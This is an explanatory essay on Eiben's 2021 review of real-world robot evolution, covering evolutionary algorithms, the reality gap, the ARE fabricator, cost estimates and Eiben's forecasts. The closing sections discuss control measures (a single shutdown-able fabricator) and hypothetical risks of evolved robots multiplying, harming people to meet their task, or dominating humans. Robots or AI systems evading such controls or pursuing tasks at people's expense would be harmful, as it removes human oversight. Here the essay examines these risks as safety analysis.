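# Gusz Eiben's "Real-World Robot Evolution: Why Would It (Not) Work?" (2021)

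## Robot evolution before 2021

*Real-World Robot Evolution: Why Would it (not) Work?* is a Mini Review by A.E. (Gusz) Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published on 27 July 2021 in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. For decades, engineers have used software that imitates natural evolution to design things, including robots. Eiben asks whether physical robots could evolve too, producing offspring in hardware, with both bodies and control software changing over the generations. The methods developed on computers might carry over, or they might fail when every candidate has to be physically built.

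The paper's motivating example is a robot for monitoring a remote rain forest. Nobody knows in advance whether such a robot should have legs or wheels, or whether it should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush whatever is in its way. The main reason to think artificial evolution might solve this problem is that natural evolution has solved similar ones.

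### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and makes varied copies of them. With robots, the algorithm copies a digital specification, not the machine itself. In terms borrowed from biology, the specification is the genotype and the robot built from it is the phenotype. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) call the genotype the robotic equivalent of DNA.

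*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) is a good example because its robots are so simple. Each is a small stack of cubes held together with hot glue. Some cubes are plain wood, and others contain a motor that swings one face back and forth. The genotype is a list of one to five genes, one per cube. Each gene specifies which kind of cube to pick up, how to turn it, where on the stack to glue it and, for a motor cube, how far and with what timing the motor swings. The list therefore specifies both the robot's body (its physical form) and its brain (the software that controls it), although the brain is only two numbers per motor.

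A genotype might have three genes, for a motor cube, a wooden cube and another motor cube. A robot arm glues the cubes together in that order and carries the finished robot to a test area. The motors run for a few seconds while an overhead camera records how far the robot travels. The robot's fitness is this distance divided by the time. After ten robots have been built and tested this way, the algorithm fills the ten places in the next generation. The fittest genotypes are copied unchanged. For the remaining places, the algorithm draws parents at random. A robot with fitness f has a chance of f/F in each draw, where F is the sum of all ten fitness scores, so a robot that covers 6 cm per second is twice as likely to be drawn as one that covers 3.

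Mutation and crossover make the offspring differ from their parents. Mutation adds a gene, deletes one or changes a single value, so the three-cube robot might gain a fourth cube or swing a motor wider. Crossover joins the first few genes of one parent to the last few of another. The arm then builds the new robots and the cycle repeats. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of walking, but without one it needs many trials.

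### Why most robots evolved on a computer

According to Bongard's (2013) review of evolutionary robotics, experimenters usually start in simulation because evolution takes so many trials, and they build a physical version of the best robot afterwards, if at all. In a well-known experiment, described in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) needed about 100,000 evaluations per run. In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (2017) needed about a day to print and assemble one small robot. At that pace, building 100,000 robots would take about 270 years.

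Controllers are much easier to evolve than bodies because they are code, so a laboratory can test a thousand of them in turn on one robot. Experimenters evolved controllers on physical robots this way as early as the 1990s, without changing the bodies. Eiben wrote in 2021 that the great majority of publications were still about evolving controllers digitally for fixed bodies, and that almost all of the few about evolving bodies used only simulation.

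Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which Floreano and Keller describe in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), were pioneering work on evolving robots' bodies and controllers together. Sims had two simulated robots compete for control of a cube. Some evolved a pair of arm-like structures to hold it. Others evolved a segment so large and heavy that the opponent could not move it once it lay on top of the cube.

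The reality gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built, so robots that evolve in simulation may not work in reality. Engineers ordinarily accept that simulators simplify, but an evolutionary algorithm makes the problem worse because it selects whatever scores well. If the simulated floor grips too firmly, robots that depend on the extra grip will score well and reproduce. Jelisavcic and colleagues describe this tendency to exploit physically implausible features of the simulated world. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) adds that the best solutions are often those that exploit the dynamics of the robot and the peculiarities of its surroundings, and that these solutions are also the hardest to simulate. An experimenter who discards the designs that the simulator handles badly will therefore discard many good ones too.

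Lipson and Pollack supplied some of the clearest numbers on the gap. In simulation, they evolved robots made of bars, linear motors and artificial neurons, starting from 200 robots with no parts. Runs typically lasted 300 to 600 generations. They then 3D-printed three of the winners, each in one piece with its ball joints already in their sockets, and snapped the motors in by hand. The distances below are for the same number of movement cycles, with the physical figures corrected for the smaller scale of the printed robots.

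| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

Lipson and Pollack attributed the shortfall to limbs slipping on the surface, meaning that the simulated friction was unrealistic. They also stressed that all three machines moved by the same mechanical principle as their virtual originals, which is true and was impressive in 2000. But an evolutionary algorithm favours robots that score better than their rivals, and the slowest of the three in simulation was the fastest on the floor. Choosing the best of them by simulated score would therefore have picked the wrong robot, although three machines are a tiny sample.

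### Six requirements for evolution in hardware

Testing every robot physically gets rid of the reality gap and brings back all the costs that simulation avoided. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, tried to work out what such a system would need. They had more than robots in mind. Their "Evolution of Things" also took in engineered bacteria and synthetic chemical systems, and the comparison is instructive, because bacteria reproduce for free and are hard to steer, while robots are easy to program and do not reproduce. They named six "grand challenges", which Eiben lists again in 2021 in a form adapted to robots:

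1. **Body types.** A suitable design space of all the robots that the system could make.
2. **How to start.** A production system that delivers physical offspring.
3. **How to stop.** A switch that ends evolution if necessary, to prevent what Eiben calls the "Jurassic Park problem".
4. **Evolvability and rate of evolution.** Good progress in real time.
5. **Process control.** A manager to steer evolution, whether a human, an algorithm or both.
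6. **Body-mind coevolution and lifetime learning.** A period of infant learning soon after birth, in which the robot adapts its inherited brain to its inherited body.

How fast robots must evolve depends on the job. The 2012 paper contrasts medical nano-robots, which would have to adapt to a patient within hours, with explorers on Mars, where people could wait months for a decent design. The last requirement arises because a child robot's body is a mixture of its parents' bodies, and the controller it inherits may have no commands for a motor that neither parent had in that position. Two good parents can therefore produce a child that cannot move, at least until it has practised.

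Eiben and colleagues also wanted the robots, rather than a central program, to decide when and with whom to mate. They conceded that evolution could be physical even if a central program made those decisions.

### The physical precursors

The first project on Eiben's list to evolve real robots came from biology. Long and colleagues wanted to know how backbones evolved in early vertebrates, so they built swimming robot fish. They evolved the stiffness of the artificial tail, which, as Bongard explains, affects how fast a robot swims and how well it turns. The team built each new generation by hand, which took days to weeks, and managed only a few experiments of a few generations each. This may have been enough for the biology, but the process was far too slow for designing robots. The robots also never existed at the same time, because the team built and tested them one by one.

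Brodbeck and colleagues had a robot arm build the robots. They ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for 500 candidates in all. They evolved the bodies in every experiment and the motor settings in three. About 96% of the construction attempts succeeded. The robots got faster in all five experiments. In one, the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 cm per second in the first generation to 6.7 in the last. People still took the robots apart after testing and cleaned off the glue.

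The robot arm could lift no more than 550 grams, which limited each robot to three motor cubes, and it could only build robots that stayed upright at every stage of assembly. For the fifth and last experiment, the team dropped the stability rule and had a person steady the wobbly robots. An operator also inspected the finished robots and switched off any motor that looked likely to hit another cube. This run produced the widest variety of bodies and the fastest robots, at 7.2 cm per second. Brodbeck and colleagues argue that construction limits affected diversity more than the environment did. The speeds are weaker evidence that these limits had held evolution back, since this run began with genotypes that had done well in earlier ones and had a head start of 5.0 cm per second.

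A central program ran Brodbeck's experiments, and the robots never met. Robots did meet in the Robot Baby Project, which Eiben's group carried out in 2016 and published in 2017. Jelisavcic and colleagues started with two human-designed robots, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", and took them through one complete life cycle. The bodies consisted of printed blocks and motorised hinges around a core that held a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Each block took three hours to print, and people assembled everything by hand.

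Each parent first had to learn to walk by trying one gait after another while an overhead camera measured its progress. After 30 attempts, which took 20 to 30 minutes, it could cross the arena. The physical robots learned markedly worse than simulated ones, partly because an average of 1.5 motors broke per run. A robot that reached a red light in one corner counted as an adult and broadcast its readiness to mate over the wireless network. When both robots had arrived and agreed to mate, they sent their genotypes to a server. Each genotype was a tree of parts, and the server swapped randomly chosen branches between the two and applied mutation. The team then printed and assembled the child, whose colours showed which parts came from which parent.

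The project involved three robots: two parents and one child. Newspapers around the world covered the child, but strictly speaking nothing had evolved, because with only two parents there was no choice of mate and therefore no selection. The team wrote that they had not aimed for an evolving population. The project did have a working version of each stage, including the infant learning that Brodbeck's robots lacked. The robots also had light sensors, although Eiben and colleagues later counted them among the machines without any. Their walking pattern was a fixed cycle that did not respond to the sensor readings.

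Jelisavcic and colleagues thought the rest depended mostly on resources. With more printers and parts made in advance, they expected to build at least six robots a day and 100 in a month, with no more than 40 alive at once in an arena of about 80 square metres. They had some basis for choosing 100, since simulated robots of the same type had learned to move much better within 100 births. But the team assumed that hand assembly would keep up and that the motors would last.

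### The ARE project

VU Magazine (2018), published by Eiben's university, reported that a lack of money had delayed the work for two years, until the EPSRC, a British research council, agreed to fund a larger project. The project, Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), was a collaboration between the University of York, Edinburgh Napier University, the University of the West of England in Bristol and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* page gives its dates as 1 August 2018 to 31 December 2022.

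Alan Winfield, who led the Bristol part, set out the plan in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018). A "birth clinic" would print robots and fit them with ready-made "organs" such as motors and sensors. The new robots would train in a nursery and then be tested for fitness in a mock nuclear plant, and the best would become parents. Because evolving real robots is slow and expensive, a simulated population would evolve alongside them, and simulated and physical robots could interbreed. Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, describe the goal as a complete EvoSphere, Eiben's name for a robot habitat with a fabricator, a training facility and an arena.

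The birth clinic came first. *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, by Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, presented a proof of concept in 2019. A printer made the robot's skeleton, and a robot arm attached the organs and connected them with cables. People still had to carry the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area and attach parts that the arm could not, such as wheels. The final design was meant to eliminate both manual steps.

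ARE was still running when Eiben wrote the 2021 paper. He wrote that a system meeting all six requirements of 2012 "has never been realized". He granted that a handful had come close, but their robots were so simple that he called a physical version of them "practically useless". Brodbeck's arm had built hundreds of robots, but they learned nothing in their lifetimes. The Robot Baby Project included learning and mating but stopped after one child.

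## The obstacles named in the 2021 paper and Eiben's answers

### The case for and against

Eiben admits that his argument from nature may sound like wishful thinking, and adds a more technical one based on over 40 years of evolutionary computing. Many conventional design methods need a formula for a design's quality so that they can follow its slope towards better designs. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it can still work when there is no formula, when the scores are noisy or when a tiny change in the design makes the score jump. A robot walking over rough ground presents all three difficulties.

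Natural evolution took billions of years, and biologists still understand its mechanisms poorly. The poor understanding doesn't worry Eiben much, because evolutionary algorithms already work with crude versions of selection, reproduction and heredity. He thinks engineers can copy the principles and ignore the biological details. He takes the slowness far more seriously, and writes that evolving real robots "will not work, unless made very sample efficient", which means reaching a good result after building and testing only a few robots.

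Nature is good evidence that evolution can design bodies, but not that it can do so with a laboratory's resources. Eiben concedes this later in the paper, calling natural evolution extremely wasteful. The successes of evolutionary computing are more relevant because they came within practical limits, but few of them involved evolving a body and a brain together, and progress on that problem has been poor. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) report in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* that the creatures Sims published in 1994 had about six segments on average, and that surveys of later work show no significant increase in size or complexity, despite the enormous growth in computing power. Simulated robots cost almost nothing, so a shortage of trials can't fully explain the stagnation, and evolution in a laboratory might stagnate too, even if it could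 print robots for free.

The comparison with nature is weakest for reproduction. In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, Winfield contrasts an "evofactory", which builds each new generation, with "smart matter" that mates and replicates itself. The Symbrion project, in which small robots docked together to form larger ones, was meant to achieve smart matter but had only limited success. Eiben chose the factory, partly for safety, but building each robot this way takes time.

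### Speed and cost

Eiben's paper compares the time needed for two kinds of trial. In an evolutionary trial, the system builds and tests a new robot. In a learning trial, it installs and tests a new controller in an existing robot. Eiben assumes 12 hours to build a robot, 10 seconds to compute and install a controller, and 1 minute for a test. With one fabricator, 1,000 evolutionary trials would take about 501 days, all but 19 hours of it spent building robots. The table uses the same figures and adds a plan that combines both kinds of trial.

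| Plan | Robots built | Controllers tested | Building time | Installing and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trials only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 days | 19 hours | 501 days |
| Learning trials in one existing robot | 0 | 1,000 | none | 19 hours | 19 hours |
| 50 robots with 200 learning trials each | 50 | 10,000 | 25 days | 8 days | 33 days |

The combined plan tests ten times as many controllers as the evolutionary one in about a fifteenth of the time. It could be even faster if the fabricator started on the next robot during the 200 learning trials, which take about four hours.

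Eiben calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out a good deal, including time for failed builds and repairs, which would lengthen every plan. Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues had already warned in *The Triangle of Life* (2013) that "real hardware always breaks down". If motors broke at the rate they did in the Robot Baby Project, 200 learning trials would break ten motors in every robot, so learning uses more materials than it appears to.

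Building robots in parallel would shorten the planned experiments. Hale and colleagues proposed several printers for each robot arm, because printing a skeleton takes hours and assembling the robot takes much less time. Ten printers might cut 500 days to 50 if the arm could assemble robots fast enough, although the robots would use just as much plastic. By cost, Eiben means time, effort and materials. He gives no prices, so readers can't use his estimate to judge whether they could afford such a system.

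The more serious omission is that a better brain may not make up for a worse body. The 33-day plan tries only 50 bodies instead of 1,000, and learning can't add a missing wheel. In *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2020) tested how far learning could go with simulated populations of 100 varied bodies. Every body had at least one sensor and one wheel or powered joint. Each robot had up to 1,000 one-minute trials to learn to reach a beacon, although the experimenters stopped early if it had not moved in 50 trials. A median of 7 robots in 100 succeeded in an empty arena, and 2 in 100 succeeded with a wall in the way. A better learning algorithm might have rescued some of the others, but it seems likely that most of these bodies were bad. Learning can get more out of each body, but evolution still has to find good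 bodies for it to work with.

### Mismatched bodies and brains

A child robot's inherited brain may not suit its inherited body, which is why the 2012 list called for infant learning. Even if it does, it is only one of many brains that could control this body, and probably not the best. Eiben's answer is the Triangle of Life, the life cycle that he and his colleagues introduced in 2013. It runs from a robot's own conception to the conception of its offspring, in three stages:

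1. Construction, which Eiben calls morphogenesis. The fabricator turns a genotype into a physical robot.
2. Infancy. The robot's body stays the same while it tries out controllers and practises skills such as walking, avoiding obstacles and grabbing objects. It then takes an examination that measures its fitness. If it passes, it becomes a fertile adult, and if it fails, the system removes it.
3. Maturity. The adult does its job, may go on learning, and can have offspring.

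Almost any search method can do the learning, including a second evolutionary algorithm that evolves controllers for a single body. But engineers usually tune a learning method to a robot they know, and when bodies evolve, nobody knows the next one in advance. *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots* (2022) therefore treats insensitivity to body shape as a requirement, alongside speed and final performance.

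Infant robots may not reproduce, because the fabricator might then spend 12 hours building the offspring of an untested robot that turns out to perform badly. Waiting also makes the fitness score fairer, since a robot with a good body but a bad inherited brain has time to learn before it is tested.

Cheney and colleagues worried more about losing good new bodies. In their example, a walking robot acquires longer legs that could make it faster, but its old controller pushes too weakly to swing them, so the robot stumbles and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm discards it. Their remedy is to record how many generations have passed since each robot's body last changed, and to let a robot displace another only if it performs better and its body is at least as new. A new body therefore never has to compete with an older one whose controller has had longer to adapt, and it may have offspring in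 the meantime.

In simulations of soft robots made of small cubes, protecting new bodies increased the average distance travelled by the best robots from 21.7 to 32.0 cube-lengths across 30 runs. Protecting new controllers instead gave only 22.0, which suggests that the benefit did not come merely from keeping a more varied population.

Eiben sees his system and Cheney's as having different priorities. His protects the population from a newcomer's possibly inferior genes, while Cheney's protects the newcomer from a possibly superior population. He gets the details of Cheney's system slightly wrong when he describes a protected period during which it cannot remove a new robot. Cheney and colleagues considered a fixed period but decided against it, because the time a controller needs to readapt depends on the body, the brain and the task. In the version they tested, another new body could still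 replace a new one.

For physical robots, Eiben's priorities make more sense. Each of Cheney's runs tested about 125,000 robots, roughly half of them with altered bodies, and at 12 hours per body one run would take about 86 years. But the objection to a fixed period also applies to Eiben's infancy period, because someone has to decide when to hold the examination. In the empty arena of Buchanan and colleagues, one body in 100 would have passed after 100 trials and seven in 100 after 1,000, so an early examination would have rejected most of the good bodies. In 2021 Eiben wrote that a comparison of the two approaches was under way.

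Learning might also speed up evolution. Luo and Stuurman (2021), in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, found in simulation that robots with an infancy needed fewer generations to reach a given fitness. Eiben also reports promising results from "Lamarckian" systems, which write what a robot has learned back into its genotype so its offspring inherit it.

### Parts, filters and human help

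Eiben considers construction the most technically challenging of the three stages. No printer can produce a complete working robot, because it can't make good motors or circuit boards. The ARE fabricator therefore depends on ready-made organs. This limits what evolution can use, and a simulator won't necessarily reveal the limits. When Hale and colleagues let robots evolve in simulation without any checks, they got one with more organs than the fabricator had in stock, one too large for the printer, and one whose organs overlapped. The robot with overlapping organs scored well because of a bug in the simulator.

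Eiben's remedy is a genotype filter, which checks a robot's specification and rejects bad designs before anything is built. Combining two parents' genotypes takes almost no time, and the expense begins only when the fabricator starts work, so the obvious time to stop a bad design is before fabrication. He discusses two filters, the first of which checks manufacturability, or whether this particular fabricator can make the robot. For instance, the arm needs a clear path to each place where it must attach an organ, and the skeleton must not have overhangs that the printer can't support. The second checks viability, or whether the robot meets the minimum requirements for operating, such as having a battery and a motor.

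In *Evolution of Diverse, Manufacturable Robot Body Plans* (2020), by Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, the fabricator could have made 6.8% of the distinct random designs, but only 2.2% of all the designs were manufacturable and had at least one wheel and one sensor. The team then searched for unusual designs and deleted any organ that the arm could not attach. More than half of the resulting designs were manufacturable, but still only 2.2% to 3.5% of them all met both conditions, presumably because deleting organs often left only the plastic body.

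If 2.2% of random designs are usable, a filter would prevent about 44 useless fabrication attempts for every usable robot. The offspring of working robots should be usable more often than random designs, but some filtering still looks indispensable. The risk is that evolution may need to pass through unbuildable designs to reach an excellent robot, and a filter would remove them. Hale and colleagues suggest keeping some of these designs in the population with a low score, which is possible in simulation. Passing a viability test also says little about how well a robot will perform. The 100 bodies tested on finding the beacon had all passed a similar test, but they mostly failed to find it.

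Eiben also allows for human help, and divides evolving robot systems into four types according to whether people help with selection, reproduction, both or neither.

| | Humans help select | No human help with selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans help build** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **No human help with building** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

Type 1 resembles a breeding farm. To design the rain forest robot, engineers could build a mock forest in a garden, help assemble the robots, and choose which ones should breed. Once they had a good design, they would stop breeding robots and manufacture copies of it. Type 4 is for places where people can't intervene. Eiben's example is terraforming another planet, where an automated factory would make robots from stored parts or local materials. The environment would eliminate robots that could not function, and a built-in preference for capable mates would favour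 those that did their job well. Evolution would never stop, so the population could adapt when conditions changed.

The breeding farm is a sensible shortcut, since it keeps selection and heredity while avoiding the hardest automation. The table is less useful as a measure of progress because, taken literally, it puts the experiments in which Brodbeck's robot arm worked unaided in Type 4, along with the factory on another planet.

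### Robots that adjust their own bodies

In all of these answers, Eiben assumes that a new body requires a new robot. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, avoided building a new robot for each body by using a four-legged robot that can change its own leg length. Eiben does not mention this approach in his paper. Motors in each leg lengthen the upper segment by up to 25 mm and the lower one by up to 95 mm. The genotype contains two leg lengths and eight gait settings. To test a new genotype, the robot adjusts its legs and walks 1.5 metres forward and back, within about a minute.

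Each experiment involved 192 one-minute tests, or a little over three hours of testing. Building 192 robots at 12 hours each would take 96 days. The team evolved the robot at its normal voltage and again at a lower one, which cut the speed and strength of the motors by about 20%. The final robots used 50% of the available leg extension on average at the normal voltage and 35% at the lower one. Shorter legs act like a lower gear, so they are a sensible adaptation to weaker motors. Of five robots that had evolved at the normal voltage, the fastest lost 38% of its speed when the team reduced the power, which shows that the lower voltage hampered a design evolved at the normal one.

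*Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020), a later study with the same robot, found that different walking surfaces also led to different bodies and gaits. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* reports that the evolved robots did better on unfamiliar surfaces that resembled the ones they had evolved on.

This is real evolution of bodies in hardware, but only within narrow limits. The robot cannot grow a fifth leg or replace its legs with wheels, which is the sort of choice Eiben wants evolution to make in the rain forest. Someone also had to step in every one to five minutes, for example when the robot fell over. But for a machine whose general form is already settled, self-adjustment seems a much cheaper way to adapt than using a factory.

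### Mixing simulated and physical robots

Filters and learning reduce the number of robots that have to be built, but simulation is still far cheaper. Some earlier researchers evolved robots in simulation and occasionally built one to check the results. Eiben prefers hybrid evolution, the closer combination planned for the ARE project. Hale and colleagues describe how it would work:

1. Both populations use the same genetic code, so any genotype can specify a simulated robot or a physical one.
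2. The two populations evolve at the same time, each under its own evolutionary algorithm.
3. A program called the Ecosystem Manager passes genotypes and test results between them. A child can have two simulated parents, two physical ones or one of each.
4. The child's genotype goes to the simulator, the fabricator or both.
5. Results from physical tests carry more weight, because simulated robots vastly outnumber physical ones.

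The simulator quickly finds promising features, and the physical tests supply genes that have worked in reality. In a more advanced version, the physical results would also help correct the simulator.

Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass while one physical robot was being evaluated. A design like Lipson and Pollack's Pusher, which did far better in simulation than on the floor, could therefore take over the simulated population long before anyone discovered the problem. Giving the physical tests more weight helps, but if they are weighted too heavily, a few noisy measurements will steer the evolution of thousands of simulated robots. Hybrid evolution can reduce the damage from the reality gap only if physical results arrive often enough to influence the simulated population.

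### Better robots and a better theory

Eiben adds that an evolutionary system for the real world "needs robots that work in the real world". Robots need sensors, and controllers that respond to them, so evolution has to design the sensors along with the body and brain. They also need practical skills, and Eiben lists seven, including following an object, crossing different terrains and carrying things. A robot could do a useful job, such as collecting soil samples, only if it had enough of these skills.

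Many of the skills depend on the body, so every newborn robot has to learn them afresh. If each of the seven skills took 200 trials, a robot would spend about 27 hours in training, more than twice as long as the fabricator took to build it. Learning would no longer be the faster stage, even though some skills would probably make others easier to learn and several robots could train at once.

Testing must also be automated, to guide the infant robots' learning and to score the adults. In 2021 Eiben knew of no working training facility where newborn robots could learn with feedback from cameras or human users.

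Finally, he wants a science of evolving robots. Researchers could track measurable traits of bodies, such as size and symmetry, along with traits of brains and behaviour, to learn how the system's settings affect the results. Robots suit this research because they are easier to observe and reprogram than animals. Eiben says that building and running such systems "will be impossible without understanding them". That seems too strong, since he also points out that people have bred plants and animals for thousands of years, and for nearly all of that time they knew nothing about genes. But breeders could wait for many generations, and a laboratory that spends 12 hours on every robot has much more to gain from a theory.

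## The paper compared with Eiben's public vision

### From the robot baby to the nuclear plant

Eiben's team unveiled the robot baby on 26 May 2016 at Campus Party, a technology festival in Utrecht. In Australian Manufacturing's *Scientists develop world’s first robot that can procreate*, the team described it as "a significant first step in the Industrial Evolution" that could play a part in colonising Mars. The university's press release said that robots could now develop their bodies through evolution, because robot parents select partners with desirable properties. This selection was planned but was not part of the experiment, which had only two parents.

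Eiben was more careful on stage. Computable, a Dutch-language IT publication, reported that he expected evolving robots to be useful some day in places with unknown conditions, such as underwater mines and other planets. He liked to compare them to aircraft, since people had watched birds and dreamed of flying for centuries before anyone built a plane. The comparison suggests that robot evolution will work eventually, but gives little reason to expect it soon. He also asked for a stop button and conceded that nobody can rule out the misuse of research.

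The project's video had 30,000 views within a week and a half. Eiben later gave a talk about the project and its promotion, "the good, the bad, and the ugly".

Eiben was even franker in *Robotbaby trapt de industriële evolutie af*, an interview with Geluk (2017) for a speakers' agency magazine. He said that the robot baby could not recharge its battery and that the team would have to undo many simplifications. He did not know whether such robots would ever become more intelligent than a squirrel or a dog. The first phase had cost between 10,000 and 20,000 euros, and he expected a real evolutionary process over many generations to cost ten to a hundred times as much. He also said that his working hypothesis, that artificial evolution can produce artificial intelligence, was proving correct, but one robot that could barely respond to light is very weak evidence for it.

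The grant for ARE came in 2018. VU Magazine put it at over 2 million euros and reported that the robots would map and clean up old nuclear power plants, a more modest destination than Mars. Their mock plant would have pipes and rubbish on the floor but no radiation. Eiben wanted the robots no larger than a football, so that they would be easier to build and could get through small spaces in a real reactor.

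### What he said during and after ARE

Emil Rijcken interviewed Eiben for the Benelux AI association. The interview is undated, but ARE was still running, so it took place between August 2018 and December 2022. It was probably late in that period, because Eiben already expected the project to miss its goal of building robots that could clean up nuclear plants. "Typical for such visionary projects is that we will not make it," he said, but he added that with another four years of funding, the team would know how to succeed.

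In April 2022 he gave another interview for Research Outreach's *EvoSphere* (2022), a feature made in collaboration with the researchers. The feature describes evolving robots that build a working settlement on Mars before people arrive. When the interviewer asked how close a practical EvoSphere was, Eiben replied, "To be cynical: about €2M away," although ARE had already received more than €2M.

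In December 2022 Eiben and colleagues presented the work in an Open Access Government article marked as a commercial profile. They looked forward to robots that evolve in deep seas, in caves and on other planets without direct human oversight. They also wrote, with surprising restraint for a promotional article, that the underlying idea is "a working hypothesis" that would take much research to prove. The idea is that artificial evolution can produce specialised robots for different environments and tasks.

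The university's own pages vary more. On the undated page *Robotic evolution*, VU Amsterdam wonders whether artificial life forms could make other planets habitable or populate a "Robot Zoo". *Are the robots taking over?* is also undated, but it mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the end of November 2022 or later. In it, Eiben predicts that within ten years robots will have bodies suited to their jobs, keep learning by themselves, and be able to change shape. None of this requires robots to reproduce. He specifies that the changes of shape will not come from evolution, and his example, a robot vacuum cleaner that develops an arm to pick up socks, is closer to Nygaard's robot with adjustable legs than to a birth clinic.

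By 2024 VU Amsterdam was also describing a narrower practical use for robot evolution. Its *Guszti Eiben in Volkskrant* (2024), a summary of a newspaper interview, dismisses evolution as a way to design care and home robots and states that the real aim is to create AI that is actually intelligent. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which sees a use for evolution where engineers have no idea what body a robot needs, because they do have some idea of what a robot needs in a home.

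### The forecasts

Most of Eiben's dated predictions concern a few milestones. The last column of the table shows his estimate added to the publication date or, for the undated interview, to the latest date it could have taken place.

| Source | What should exist | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geluk, 2017 | New results from a larger project, if funded | 3 to 4 years | 2020 to 2021 |
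| Eiben, July 2021 | Fabricator, training facility and arena working together | 5 to 10 years | 2026 to 2031 |
| Eiben and colleagues, November 2021 | First robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously | Within a decade | By 2031 |
| Rijcken, undated | Robot breeding farms, if funded | Within 5 years | By 2027 at the latest |
| Rijcken, undated | Autonomous evolving robots in space | 10 or 15 years | By 2037 at the latest |
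| Research Outreach, April 2022 | EvoSphere with people finishing the assembly | 2 to 4 years | 2024 to 2026 |
| Research Outreach, April 2022 | EvoSphere with hands-free assembly | 5 to 10 years | 2027 to 2032 |

The forecasts are fairly consistent when compared milestone by milestone. Systems that rely on human help come first, hands-free ones take five to ten years, and space comes last. If anything, Eiben was more guarded about the timetable with journalists than with other researchers, because he usually told journalists that his estimates depended on funding. In the paper he bases the forecast on progress in materials, rapid prototyping, automated assembly and machine learning, without mentioning funding. He also told Rijcken that space would take more than money and engineering, because fundamental scientific and ethical questions had to be settled first.

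A laboratory could also meet the 2021 forecast by connecting a fabricator, a training facility and an arena, even if the system were too slow to evolve useful robots. The ethics paper of November 2021 makes a more demanding forecast, since it requires robots to evolve. But Eiben and his co-authors support that forecast by citing two papers from the ARE project, so it is not an independent estimate.

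Nitschke and Eiben are the most optimistic. In their chapter, in proof in May 2023, they write that the step to physical evolution "seems imminent". They name 3D printing as the main obstacle, and mention the hypothesis that printers will be able to make motors, processors and sensors in the coming decade. Printing whole robots would remove much of the assembly work, but the robots would still have to learn to walk and be tested to determine which should reproduce.

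### Second-order engineering

The grandest ideas from Eiben's interviews also appear in the 2021 paper, including the terraforming factory and "second order engineering", his term for what he hopes robot evolution will become. In second-order engineering, people design an evolutionary system that designs the robots, rather than designing a robot themselves as in first-order engineering. Eiben thinks this goes beyond using software to help a designer, because the robots would "develop themselves on the job".

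Eiben told Rijcken that people must still define the genetic language, the mutation and crossover operators, the fitness function, the conditions for reproduction and any learning method. They make most of these choices before the first robot exists and can't foresee all the consequences. If fitness is speed, fast robots will have many children, whatever else they do. Eiben would rather score robots on several tasks at once, which makes it harder for a robot to succeed by being good at only one but doesn't specify what it should avoid.

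In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*, Eiben and colleagues treat the same indirectness as a hazard. Evolution makes many random variants, and old features can take on new functions, so people have less influence over the finished robot and are less able to predict it. Engineers who use evolution to find unexpected good designs therefore have to accept that some unexpected results will be bad.

### One fabricator and an off switch

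Runaway evolution in a computer can fill the memory or crash the machine. Eiben worries that the consequences in the physical world could be much more severe, so he rejects any form of reproduction that robots could carry out anywhere, such as robotic equivalents of cell division, egg-laying and pregnancy. He also rejects having new robots assemble themselves from autonomous modules, even though this would not need a factory.

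Eiben instead proposes letting robots reproduce only through a Robot Fabricator, which people can shut down. A robot may send its genotype there, but it can't build a child itself. He calls the fabricator a single point of failure for the robots and a safety switch for us. He would accept a few fabricators as long as people could control them all.

The switch stops the production of new robots but not existing robots, as Eiben acknowledged to Rijcken. He had told Geluk that people must be able to turn off the robots too. At 12 hours per robot, one fabricator could make at most 730 a year, so for now its slowness is a safety feature. Faster production would make evolution practical, but it would also leave less time to notice problems.

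### Three risks and three escape routes

Eiben wrote the ethics paper with Jacintha Ellers, Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. They argue that evolving robots would not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. Ants and wasps achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation, and robots with physical bodies might do the same. They distinguish three risks:

- Multiplication: robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, like a plague of locusts.
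- Maladaptation: robots evolve behaviour that helps with their task but harms people, such as dismantling houses for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber.
- Domination: robots become superior to people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability, and end up arranging human life as a parent arranges a child's.

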